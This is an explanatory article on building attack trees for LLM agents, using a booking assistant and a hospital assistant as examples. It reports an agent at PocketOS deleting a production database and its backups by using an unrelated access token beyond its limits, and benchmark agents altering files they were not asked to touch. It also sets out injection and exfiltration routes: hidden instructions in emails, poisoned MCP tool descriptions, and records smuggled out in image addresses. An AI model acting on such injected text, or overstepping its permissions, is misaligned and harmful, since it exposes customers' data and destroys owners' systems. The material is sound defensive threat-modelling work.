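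None of the three attacks would currently help a booking customer get customers' records, because the developer hasn't trained a model on them. The records are in the database and the assistant's memory, and the easiest way to get them is to make the assistant fetch them. If the developer later trained a model on old support emails, all three attacks would become possible leaves. Deleting an email from the mailbox afterwards would not remove its effect on that model.

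### Attacks on the agent

For prompt injection, an attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it. What the attacker gains depends on the agent's tools and permissions.

Memory poisoning plants text in an agent's lasting memory, where it can influence later sessions. An attacker may be able to do this through an ordinary conversation. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact", then retrieves and trusts it weeks later during an unrelated task. Chu cites an experiment in which attackers who could only send queries got their entries into memory 98.2% of the time.

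The 98.2% figure covers only planting the entry. For the attack to do harm, the agent must also retrieve the entry in a later session and act on it. The tree needs a SAND node with a separate leaf for each step, and the 98.2% belongs on the first leaf. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), an explainer from a company that sells memory software for agents, reports success rates from 80% to over 99% across academic studies. An analyst would have to check which steps each study measured before using its rate.

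In tool misuse, the attacker gets an agent to do harm with tools it legitimately has, and needs no new software. A customer who can steer the booking assistant may be able to get it to read the file containing the database password and send out the contents, and each action would look ordinary in a log.

A compromised tool server attacks the agent through the tools it provides. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard in which a server gives the agent a written description of each tool. The agent's software puts these descriptions into the prompt, so whoever writes them can also give the model instructions.

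SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. The attack required the user to connect a harmless-looking tool, which offered a random fact of the day, to an agent that also had a legitimate WhatsApp tool. The fact tool was harmless at first, but its server later changed the tool's description to include instructions about how to use WhatsApp. The agent then sent months of the user's private conversations to the attacker's phone number.

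The tool that did the damage already had the user's approval, so the user never had to approve a suspicious one. This also complicates the tree, because an analyst who examined each tool alone would find nothing wrong with WhatsApp and little risk in the random-facts tool. The attack exists only because the model reads both tools' descriptions in the same prompt.

### One attack under several labels

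Suppose a customer's email tells the booking assistant to remember that an address belongs to the business's accountant. The assistant saves this in its memory. A month later, the developer asks it to send the invoices to the accountant, and it sends them to the customer. These are roughly the closest labels in each catalogue.

| Catalogue | Closest labels |
|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then agent context poisoning (memory), then exfiltration via agent tool invocation |
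| OWASP list for LLM applications | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure |
| OWASP *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations* | Memory poisoning, tool misuse |
| OWASP list for agentic applications | Memory and context poisoning |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Indirect prompt injection, with privacy compromise as the objective |

ATLAS divides the attack into steps, which an analyst can place in order under a SAND node. NIST's label combines a method with an objective, and the objective is closer to a root than to a leaf. OWASP's labels are the shortest, but the choice of list affects what a developer does next. A developer who reads "prompt injection" may check only incoming emails, while one who reads "memory poisoning" may check what the assistant saves. According to Vectorize, prompt injection ends with the session and memory poisoning persists, but the example shows that they can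 also be two stages of one attack.

The LLM list's eighth entry, vector and embedding weaknesses, applies to attacks on stored data, so Vectorize overstates the gap when it says the list doesn't cover them. The entry covers the searchable stores from which many applications retrieve text, and attackers can poison those too. The agentic list mainly makes the problem easier to notice.

Overlapping labels can also make the tree's probabilities wrong. Suppose an analyst copies this attack from three catalogues and enters it under an OR node as three leaves, each with a 0.3 chance of success. Taking the maximum still gives 0.3, but treating the leaves as independent attempts gives 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, even though the customer makes the attack only once. It is safer to write out what the attacker does in each entry and merge the entries that describe the same action.

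### A general tree for machine learning

In *Threat Modeling AI/ML With the Attack Tree*, Hoseini, Suutala and colleagues (2024) apply the tree method to AI and machine learning in general. They argue that concern about attacks on these systems had grown without a comprehensive and systematic study of them. A general tree has an advantage over a catalogue because it relates steps to goals, and an analyst can prune it instead of building one from scratch.

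The paper came out before OWASP's first catalogue of threats to agents and before ATLAS's collaboration with Zenity, so anyone who reuses the tree should check the newer catalogues for attacks on memory and tool servers. It also offers little on privacy design. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) groups it with ATLAS and the OWASP list for LLM applications as resources that deal almost exclusively with security. Privacy has its own catalogues, such as the draft list of 25 agent risks from the industry consortium MLCommons, which Rijo (2026) describes in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*.

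### What the analyst has to add

No general tree or catalogue contains the path an attacker would take through a particular system. For example, the booking assistant's working folder holds the database password, which may matter more than most of the 101 techniques in ATLAS. MITRE (2026) matched reported incidents involving OpenClaw, the software behind the booking assistant, to ATLAS techniques. Its investigators still had to draw the flow of the attacks to find the chokepoints, meaning the techniques that attackers depended on and that were therefore worth blocking.

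Chu has a related objection to sorting attacks by type. A mathematically tuned change to a model's input and a poisoned document in an agent's memory may both count as "adversarial inputs", but developers have to fix the first in the model and the second in the memory software. This objection applies less to ATLAS than to a short list of attack types, because ATLAS often names the component in its newer techniques.

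Likelihood is also missing. ATLAS's maturity levels come closest, but they record whether a technique has ever worked, not how often anyone tries it. A technique that criminals have used against a bank may never be tried on a small booking service. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) similarly argues that most evaluations of attacks on machine learning concentrate on technical robustness and overlook where the system runs, what it depends on and whether the attack is feasible there.

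Statistics from security companies don't fill the gap. SmarterArticles reports that the security firm Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. At that rate, a business that receives two hundred emails a day would get about two injections a day. There is no reason to believe this figure for the booking service, because Check Point's prompts come from other systems and some of its detections may be false alarms. The rise suggests that attackers are trying the technique more often or that Check Point has got better at detecting it.

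Finally, a catalogue lists only attacks that somebody has already described. Invariant Labs published its WhatsApp demonstration in April 2025, and OWASP published its top ten with an entry for agents' supply chains eight months later. An analyst could have applied the general supply-chain entry in the older LLM list to tool servers, but only by noticing that the model reads every tool's description. Attackers can find such connections before a catalogue lists them, so the developer has to look for them in the booking assistant itself.

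## How is an attack tree built for a particular agent?

Van hamme and colleagues call their method MATRA, short for "Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment". An analyst using it works backwards from the harm. The analyst studies the system, asks its owner which outcomes would hurt the business most, breaks each outcome into the steps that would cause it, and then rates the steps. The analyst uses catalogues of attacks only at the third stage, when there is already a particular harm to explain.

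The order comes from NIST's risk assessment guide, which calls it an asset- or impact-oriented analysis. An analyst could instead start from the attackers and what they might do, or from the system's known weaknesses. The guide warns that any single starting point can hide some risks and suggests adding a second analysis that starts elsewhere. MATRA's use of catalogues partly provides this second analysis, but only for harms already on the owner's list.

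### Choosing the outcomes

The gateway is at the centre of the booking assistant's data flow diagram. It is a program that passes messages between Telegram, email, the model and the tools. Shell commands run in a separate tool engine. The developer can put this engine in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine, but the gateway stays outside it.

Van hamme and colleagues use the diagram to identify seven assets: the passwords and access keys, the messaging accounts, the files in the workspace (the assistant's working folder), the conversation history and memory, the assistant itself, the database, and the customers.

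They then choose the threat sources that have both a plausible motive and a way to reach the assistant. A malicious customer has low technical capability but can write to the support address. A competitor has moderate capability and might use email or a planted web page. An opportunistic outsider has low to moderate capability and has to wait for the assistant to read a page containing an injection. They also include accidents as a fourth source.

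For each asset, the analyst asks the owner how badly the business would suffer if the asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A Low impact is limited and quick to repair. A Moderate impact is noticeable, and recovery takes effort and extra resources. A High impact means major disruption, financial loss or damage to reputation, and recovery is slow or perhaps impossible. The owner's answers for the booking business produce nine impact scenarios.

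| Scenario | Asset | Property lost | Outcome | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS1 | Passwords and keys | Confidentiality | Access keys stolen | High |
| IS2 | Messaging accounts | Integrity | Unauthorised messages sent to customers or contacts | High |
| IS3 | Workspace | Confidentiality | Source code or secrets leaked | High |
| IS4 | Memory | Integrity | Long-term memory poisoned | Moderate |
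| IS5 | Database | Availability | Bookings and payments disrupted by heavy queries | High |
| IS6 | Database | Confidentiality | Customers' details and bookings stolen | High |
| IS7 | Assistant | Integrity | Security settings weakened | High |
| IS8 | Database | Integrity | Bookings or invoices corrupted | High |
| IS9 | Customers | Confidentiality and integrity | Customers tricked by messages from the assistant | High |

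Because eight of the nine have the same impact rating, impact does little to rank them, and the ranking depends almost entirely on likelihood.

The list also has gaps. The owner rates tampering with workspace files as High, but none of the nine scenarios covers it. The workspace holds the product's source code and deployment scripts, and the assistant can edit both. The owner's ratings also mark the confidentiality of the conversation history and memory as not applicable. The Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* rates leakage of message history as a High threat, because OpenClaw's session logs contain whole conversations and stay on disk indefinitely unless somebody rotates them. That rating is for the software in general, but an assistant that answers support emails will accumulate history that customers would not want leaked.

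### Breaking an outcome into steps

Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. Its children are the attacker's objectives, all of which must succeed, so the root is an AND node. Each objective has one or more techniques, and each technique has one or more vectors, which are the leaves of the tree and describe specific ways to use the technique against this system. For example, "indirect prompt injection" is a technique, and "indirect prompt injection through a support email" is a vector. Only one technique has to succeed for each objective, and only one vector for each technique, so objectives and techniques are OR nodes.

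The trees for the booking assistant follow a pattern with two objectives.

| Type of harm | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Manipulate the model | Get the data out |
| Loss of integrity | Manipulate the model | Carry out an unauthorised action |
| Loss of availability | Manipulate the model | Use up the system's resources |

For an accident, the first objective becomes "unexpected model behaviour" and the second stays the same, although nobody intends either, so the word "objective" fits loosely. NIST's guide suggests attack trees for adversaries and fault trees for other threats, but using one format for both makes it easy to see that a single control, such as a limit on database changes, can stop both attacks and accidents.

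The techniques come from the catalogues, and the vectors come from the data flow diagram. For the theft of customers' records (IS6), the main branches look like this:

- Steal customers' records (AND)
  - Manipulate the model (OR)
    - *Email*: hide instructions in an attachment to a support email
    - Other direct and indirect injections
  - Get the data out (OR)
    - Use a tool (OR)
      - *Command*: have the assistant send the records to an outside address with a shell command
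      - *Message*: have the assistant email them
    - Use the text of a Telegram reply (OR)
      - *Image*: have the assistant put the records in the web address of an image
      - *Link*: have it put them in the address of a link

*Image* is the least obvious of these. The assistant sends the developer a message containing an image, and the developer's Telegram app automatically requests the image from its address. That address contains the records, so the request delivers them to the attacker's server. The developer doesn't have to click anything, as they would with *Link*. The whole attack, from the assistant reading the email to the records leaving, can happen in a single turn.

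Unlike the smaller booking tree above, this one has no step for reading the database. By default that hardly matters, because anyone who can steer the assistant can have it query the database. But without that step, the tree can't show a defence that blocks the query, which becomes a problem when the developer adds a sandbox.

### Rating the steps

An analyst rates each vector twice. The first rating, capability fit, compares the attacker's technical capability with the skill the vector requires.

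| Attacker's capability | Low skill required | Moderate skill required | High skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The second rating is residual success likelihood, the chance that the vector works despite the system's existing controls. If no control applies, the rating is High. Another table combines the two ratings into a likelihood for the vector.

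| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Suppose a customer with low capability tries a vector that requires moderate skill, so capability fit is Moderate. If nothing in the system hinders the vector, its residual likelihood is High, and the combined likelihood is High.

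The analyst then gives each objective the likelihood of its most likely vector, since the attacker can choose between vectors. The scenario gets the likelihood of its least likely objective, since both objectives must succeed. This maximum–minimum rule does not account for the number of routes or steps. The analyst then uses a third table to combine the scenario's likelihood with its impact by multiplying the two ratings, with Low counting as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3.

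| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

"Likelihood" has a narrower meaning here than in NIST's guide, where it includes the probability that someone starts the attack within a stated period. Van hamme and colleagues consider motive and access only when choosing which threat sources to include. They then rate capability and controls, without specifying a period. For attacks, the rating is therefore closer to exploitability, meaning how easy a step is to carry out, and a score of 9 does not mean that a theft is likely this year.

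The scores are also useful only for ranking. NIST calls such scales semi-quantitative because the numbers don't keep their meaning outside the assessment, so a 9 is not three times as bad as a 3. The risk labels also vary between assessments. In the guide's sample table, the combinations that score 9, 6 and 3 here would be High, Moderate and Low risks, one level lower each time. Because the likelihood scale stops at Low, no control, even one that makes the attack impossible, can bring a High-impact scenario below 3.

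### A customer steals the records

In the default configuration, the malicious customer's email gives the first objective a High likelihood, and several vectors do the same for the second, so the lower of the two is High. The impact is also High because disclosing customers' personal data has regulatory consequences, which makes the risk 9.

The developer then turns on a sandbox that cuts shell commands off from the network, which reduces the likelihood that *Command* works to Low. But *Message* and *Image* don't need the shell. The messaging tool runs outside the sandbox, and the developer's own Telegram app fetches the image. Both vectors stay at High, so the likelihood of the best vector for getting the data out is still High and the risk is still 9. NIST's guide calls an attacker's response to such a defence "threat shifting" and observes that sophisticated attackers tend to move to the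 path of least resistance.

For the remaining routes, Van hamme and colleagues also propose an allow-list that restricts whom the assistant can email and a filter that removes or rewrites web addresses containing encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. With both in place, they rate the likelihood of every way of getting the data out as Low. The likelihood of manipulating the model stays High, because the assistant is supposed to read customer emails, but the scenario's likelihood is the lower of the two, so the risk falls to 3.

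The direction of this argument is convincing, because partly limiting what an injection can achieve helps little when another route out remains open. The final score is harder to accept, for two reasons.

The first is that the attacker is a customer, and the assistant's job includes answering customers' emails. An allow-list that includes customers leaves *Message* open to the attacker, but excluding them would end the support service. The developer would need a finer control, such as approving each reply or letting the assistant query only the records of the customer it is answering.

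The second is the browser. Van hamme and colleagues note that it also runs outside the sandbox, so the assistant could leak data by visiting a web address that contains the records. Neither control prevents that. If the browser can open any page, the risk would stay at 9 until the developer restricts the browser too.

The score of 3 also depends on how much skill the analyst thinks the attack requires. For an attacker with low capability, the combination table gives a Low likelihood only to vectors that require at least moderate skill. If the analyst decided that low skill was enough to get the data out, capability fit would be High, the likelihood with all the controls in place would be Moderate, and the risk would be 6. Either rating is arguable, because the customer only writes one email, but the email is cunning.

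The sandbox may do more than its unchanged 9 indicates. According to the *Sandboxing* page of OpenClaw's documentation, containers have no network access by default and use a separate workspace instead of the real one. A shell in such a container could neither reach a database over the network nor read the password file, so the customer's attack would fail before there were any records to send out. However, the developer could no longer ask about the latest sign-ups. Restoring that ability would require opening a path to the database, which would make the attack possible again. The 9 fits this looser sandbox, but the tree gives the strict one the same 9 because it has no step for reading the database.

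The sandbox also protects only the sessions that run inside it. OpenClaw's documentation describes a mode that leaves the user's main session outside the sandbox, and its minimal example uses that mode. If a developer copied the example and asked the assistant in the main session to check the support inbox, the sandbox would provide no protection.

### The assistant corrupts the records by mistake

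IS8 can occur without an attacker. In its example, the mistaken command cancels paid bookings along with the old unpaid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

Harm occurs only if the model produces a wrong command and that command changes the data. A command that contains a syntax error or only reads the database does no harm. Van hamme and colleagues rate the inherent likelihood of the model's error as Moderate. They rate the likelihood that the command changes the data as High, because the assistant can write to the database without restriction. The combined likelihood is the lower of the two, Moderate, and with a High impact this gives a risk of 6.

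The combination table would have raised the risk to 9, because it turns a Moderate first rating and a High residual likelihood into High. For accidents, Van hamme and colleagues instead cap the result at the inherent likelihood. That seems right, because the absence of controls doesn't make the model err more often. But accidents and attacks then follow different rules, and an analyst who used only the printed table would rank this accident the same as the theft.

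Giving the assistant a read-only database role, an account that can query the data but not change it, lowers the likelihood of the second condition to Low and the risk from 6 to 3. Unlike the defences against theft, this doesn't depend on recognising a bad command. But the assistant can no longer cancel any bookings, including the ones the developer wanted cancelled. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest making each change provisional until a person confirms it, which lets the assistant keep cancelling bookings but relies on that person noticing a missing condition.

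The role protects the database only if the assistant can't find another way to write to it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the production database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. According to Jer Crane, the company's head, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an unrelated access token that had broad authority at the hosting provider. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that the disruption lasted 30 hours and that the data has since been restored.

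The booking assistant's workspace contains the production database password and access keys for outside services. The developer has to replace or remove these too, or the assistant could use them to bypass the read-only account, much as PocketOS's agent bypassed its own limits.

The frequency of such errors is the least supported number in the tree, because it depends on the assistant's workload and error rate, and the case study gives neither. NIST's sample scale for accidents rates 1 to 10 events a year as Moderate and 10 to 100 as High. An assistant that changes the database 20 times a week makes about 1,000 changes a year. If one in 1,000 is harmful, there is about one accident a year and the rating is barely Moderate. If one in 50 is harmful, there are about 20 and the rating is High.

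Published measurements don't supply the error rate either. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 ordinary tasks with small, harmless-looking changes to the instructions. One task was to write a script that merges two files and can safely run more than once. In the paper's example, the agent met the requirement for safe reruns by emptying the second file, which nobody had asked it to change. On average, the agents, which included GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks correctly, but only 37% both correctly and without the harm being tested for.

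That rate does not reflect everyday use, because Chen and colleagues picked the tasks from 1,046 in which another model had already completed the work and done the damage. Their result is more useful as a warning that damage can go undetected. In the booking accident, the assistant does cancel the unpaid bookings, so a developer who checked only those would conclude that it had done its job.

### Testing the impact rating

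The score of 6 for accidental corruption conflicts with the owner's answers. The owner rates corruption of the database High when an attacker causes it and Moderate when an accident does. The scores for IS8 list accident as the threat source but use the High rating.

This happens because the impact stage gives each scenario the highest rating it received from any threat source. Corrupted records got a High because of attackers, so the accident got a High too. With the owner's rating for accidents instead, the scores change as follows.

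| Configuration | Likelihood | Risk with High impact (published) | Risk with Moderate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Moderate | High (6) | Moderate (4) |
| Read-only role | Low | Moderate (3) | Low (2) |

The read-only role lowers the risk either way, so the advice to use one still holds, but the ranking of the risks may change. If a customer's attempt to poison the assistant's memory (IS4) has a High likelihood, its Moderate impact would give it a score of 6, which equals the accident's published score but exceeds its corrected one. The correction would then change the choice of a developer with time to fix only one of them.

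The correct impact rating is less clear. A business with a recent backup can repair a wrong cancellation, which fits the scale's definition of Moderate. If the backups disappear with the data, as they briefly did at PocketOS, High is more plausible. An assessment that scores attackers and accidents separately should use the owner's separate answer for each, although the rule of taking the highest rating is cautious and keeps the list short.

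The third database scenario, IS5, raises a similar question about likelihood. A competitor plants an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the assistant to research, and the assistant runs a query heavy enough to stall the booking platform. The published risk is 9 by default and 3 once the developer limits how long queries run, how many resources they may use and how many connections they can open. But the competitor has moderate capability, so capability fit is below High only for vectors that require high skill. One of the listed vectors is a full table scan, which reads every row of a table. If that takes only low or moderate skill, the scoring tables give a Moderate likelihood after the controls and a risk of 6 rather than 3.

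These checks are possible because Van hamme and colleagues publish their tables and rate each vector separately. They acknowledge that the likelihoods rest on expert judgement, and they use coarse scales partly to limit its effect. Coarse scales hide small disagreements but magnify those that cross a boundary between levels. In IS5, changing the skill rating by one level doubles the final score.

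### Attacks that don't fit the pattern

Van hamme and colleagues also acknowledge that a tree can contain only what the analyst knows or the catalogues list. They argue that its structure makes gaps easy to locate, since a new technique belongs under a particular objective. That works for a new kind of injection or a new way to get data out, but less well for an attack that doesn't need the first objective.

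Two of the four cases in MITRE's February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw fit the trees fairly well. In one, researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on that users download to extend the assistant. In the other, a web page injected instructions that persisted in later prompts and let the attacker keep sending commands.

The remaining two don't fit, because every adversarial tree for the booking assistant makes manipulating the model a necessary step, and neither required it. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet and could read the credentials for connected services from the configuration file. In the other, a researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the assistant's settings and take over the whole machine.

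These attacks need a new branch directly under the root, as an alternative to the existing pair of objectives. They also change how useful the controls are. An attacker who controls the developer's machine can read the database password and connect directly, so a filter on the assistant's Telegram replies would not hinder them. A software update can fix a known flaw of this kind, and closing an exposed control panel is easy, but a developer relying on the published tree might not think to do either.

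Flaws in OpenClaw's ordinary program code are common enough to deserve their own branches. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts 470 OpenClaw security advisories by the part affected and the type of attack. The recurring design flaws include identities that can change in the part that receives messages, and mistakes in parsing a command before deciding whether to allow it. Such flaws can weaken the controls in the trees. For example, an allow-list can fail to block a forbidden command if the code that checks it misreads the command.

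The case study also covers only a single agent. If the booking assistant delegated tasks to a second agent, an injected instruction could reach the second agent in a message that looked like a normal request from the first. Van hamme and colleagues expect that MATRA may need extensions to follow an attack from agent to agent.

The decision to leave privacy out of MATRA affects the first rating. NIST's guide counts harm to individuals, such as identity theft or damage to someone's reputation, as well as harm to the organisation. In MATRA, the owner is asked about business impact. The theft of customers' records is rated High because regulators may penalise the business, but a harm that affects customers and doesn't hurt the business would be rated Low, if the owner mentioned it at all.

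## How can an attack tree compare defences?

Van hamme and colleagues' three-level ratings can show that a defence leaves a risk unchanged, but they are too coarse to compare two defences that each help a little. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) use a finer scale. They score each leaf of an attack–defence tree using a standard system for rating software flaws, then recalculate the tree with different sets of defences and list what each set costs.

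The example is a hospital assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians through a web application. An orchestrator, the software that runs the agent, plans tasks, fetches patient records, calls outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases, and sends prompts to the language model.

Each of three attacker goals has its own tree: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to the records. An attacker could interfere with medical procedures through prompt injection, badly managed sessions, errors in the orchestrator, tampering with the model, or intercepted web traffic. Almost every branch uses a SAND node to join a set of preconditions to an execution step. For prompt injection, the precondition is some control over what reaches the model, and the execution step is delivering a prompt that works. Separating the two shows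 whether a defence keeps attackers away from the model or makes the model harder to exploit once they reach it.

### How CVSS rates a step

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1, because most of the flaws they draw on have official scores in that version. Part of the score measures exploitability. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula:

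Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor has a few permitted values.

| Factor | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker must be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local access 0.55, physical access 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Whether the attack needs special conditions, such as rare timing | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
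| Privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | Whether somebody other than the attacker must do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction has an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89, the highest possible. The same attack with high complexity scores 2.22.

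These weights reflect expert opinion about severity. According to the CVSS specification, as quoted on dotat.at, the designers sorted real flaws into severity levels, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched those levels.

The hospital assistant is still a design, so it has no recorded flaws. For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for another product's published flaw that resembles the step, and copy that flaw's four values. If several fit, they use the most exploitable. If none fits, they adapt the values of a similar flaw and record their reasons. This gives five ways to control what reaches the model, all over the network.

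| Precondition | Complexity | Privileges | User interaction | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infect a user's computer | Low | None | None | 3.89 |
| Take over a user's account | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Be a malicious user | Low | Low | None | 2.84 |
| Intercept web traffic | High | None | None | 2.22 |
| Steal a session key or access key | Low | Low | Required | 2.07 |

Borrowing lets the analyst score a system before anybody has built it, but the score depends heavily on which flaw the analyst borrows from. The infected computer has the highest score in the table because the borrowed flaws need no action by the user. If the malware comes in an attachment that a clinician has to open, the score is 2.84.

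The records can also be wrong. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* that NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA passed on a notice of a flaw rated 10 out of 10 in the database software SQLite. An AI had invented the flaw, and SQLite's creator had to press for the notice to be withdrawn.

### From steps to a base score

The preconditions are alternatives, so the OR node takes the highest score, 3.89. The attacker also has a choice at the execution step, between direct and indirect injection. Nagaraja and Bahsi copy three of this step's values from published injection flaws but base its complexity on the preconditions. Its complexity is low if most of the preconditions have low complexity, and high otherwise, including when there is a tie. They reason that an attacker with a stable foothold will find the next step easier than one who depends on rare timing. Four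 of the five preconditions have low complexity, so the execution step does too, and it scores 3.89. The SAND node takes the lower of the two scores, which is also 3.89.

Impact enters only at the root. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability (C, I and A) at 0, 0.22 or 0.56 each, and combines them:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Interfering with medical procedures is mainly a loss of integrity, so I is 0.56, C and A are 0, and the impact is 3.60. The base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Here the sum is 3.60 + 3.89 = 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5, which is High severity.

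Analysts have to assign impact only at the root, because the same step can appear in several trees. Taking over a clinician's session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to change a treatment or read a record, but the harm is different. Adding impact at every step would also count the same harm several times along one path.

### Four sets of defences

Each defence changes one or more of the four values at a leaf. For instance, strong multi-factor authentication raises the privileges needed to take over an account from low to high, which lowers that leaf's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give each defence a cost level, from 1 for a minor configuration change to 4 for an organisation-wide programme. The levels account for engineering work, infrastructure, running costs and disruption to users.

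| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Harden the easiest precondition | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Execution guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

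Hardening the easiest precondition means tying each session to a registered computer. That makes an infected computer much less useful to attackers, but they can take over an account instead, so the path's score only falls to 2.84. An analyst who assumed the clinician has to open an attachment would have scored the path at 2.84 even without a defence.

The execution guardrails clean up unusual characters and wording in prompts, use delimiters to separate instructions from data, and filter out attempts to override the assistant's rules. They are the cheapest option for a hospital that can't change its infrastructure.

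Human approval of high-impact actions lowers the execution score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the path's score doesn't change because the preconditions already limit it to 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it can keep a hospital from paying for a second defence that wouldn't lower the path's score further. They still suggest human approval as a last safeguard for important clinical actions.

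The tree probably undervalues that safeguard. An attacker now has to get past both hardened preconditions and a reviewer, but taking the minimum ignores the extra obstacle. The CVSS user interaction factor was designed for cases such as a victim opening a file, so the formula applies the same reduction whether the reviewer refuses one bad action in a hundred or ninety-nine. A clinician may also catch wrong advice that no attack caused. The trees have no branch for such errors because they reuse a list of threats from an earlier paper, in which Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed that the model's outputs were trustworthy.

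The four scenarios also leave out a promising combination, in which the hospital adds human approval to the guardrails without changing the preconditions. By the paper's formulas, this would lower both the execution score and the path's score to 1.62, the same result as hardening every precondition. On the path for orchestrator errors, controls on execution alone also reach 1.62, at cost levels 2–4, while hardening all the preconditions reaches that score at levels 3–4.

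### Reading the costs

Hardening all the preconditions would cost more than hardening one of them, even though the cost column lists the first at 2–3 and the second at 3, because it includes the same session controls plus five other measures. The range gives the levels of the individual measures, which the paper doesn't total. A total wouldn't be meaningful, because the levels, like MATRA's risk scores, are useful only for ranking. The table therefore doesn't show which combination of controls gives the largest reduction per unit of cost, which is one of the paper's own research questions. To work that out, a hospital would have to add its own estimates of money or staff time.

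The tree is better at finding measures that don't change the score. The full set of hardened preconditions includes multi-factor authentication and short-lived session tokens. Without the tokens, account takeover would still score only 1.23, and the path would stay at 1.62.

The same reasoning gives a less believable result for the guardrails. Complexity has only two levels, and each guardrail raises the complexity of the execution step to high, so a weak guardrail scores the same as a strong one. The delimiters, at cost level 1, would therefore achieve the whole reduction to 2.22 by themselves, even though marking text as untrusted does not create a hard boundary.

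Some defences can't change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave out logging, alerts and regular key replacement because these shorten an attack or help people respond to it without making it harder to succeed once. They also treat the impact of a successful attack as fixed. If the hospital limits the assistant to the records of the patient under discussion, a successful injection exposes far less, but the score for leaked records falls only if the analyst can describe the limit as an extra privilege the attacker needs. A hospital that chose its defences by these scores alone would tend to neglect David C's advice to limit what a successful injection can do.

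### Why most paths score 7.5

Across the three trees, 13 of the 15 main branches have a base score of 7.5 before any defences. These include prompt injection, a tampered model and an endless loop of tool calls.

Nagaraja and Bahsi give two main reasons why many different attacks get the same CVSS score. They chose attack surfaces that an attacker can reach over a network, usually with low complexity and no privileges or user interaction. They also gave each goal a high impact on just one of confidentiality, integrity and availability. CVSS allows few values for each factor, which leaves little room for the scores to differ. They add that high scores are to be expected because the assessment covers an early design with no defences.

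That explanation is correct, but the problem is more basic. The maximum exploitability is 3.89, and the impact is 3.60 for all three goals, so no path in the study could score above 7.5. The method also pushes scores towards that maximum, because the analyst picks the most exploitable of the matching flaws and each OR node then takes the value of its most exploitable child. One easy leaf on each side of the SAND node is enough to reach 7.5, however hard the other leaves are. Because the impact is fixed, the scores also can't show whether a harmful change to a patient's treatment is worse than an hour without access to records.

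Nagaraja and Bahsi say that risks with the same score are not necessarily equivalent, and that how much a defence lowers a path's score matters more than the score itself. The tree also shows where the weak points are. Prompt injection depends on users' computers and how prompts are handled, while orchestrator errors depend on integrity checks and keeping users' contexts separate. These weak points are useful to know, but an engineer can find them by drawing the tree without scoring it.

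### When more options make a system look safer

The rule that sets the complexity of the execution step has a flaw. Suppose an attacker has one precondition available, which has low complexity and scores 3.89. The execution step then also has low complexity, so it scores 3.89 and the path's base score is 7.5.

Now suppose the attacker discovers two more preconditions, both with high complexity. The easy one is still available, so the preconditions still score 3.89. But two of the three now have high complexity, so the execution score drops to 2.22 and the base score to 5.9. The lower base score makes the system look safer, even though the attacker has more options.

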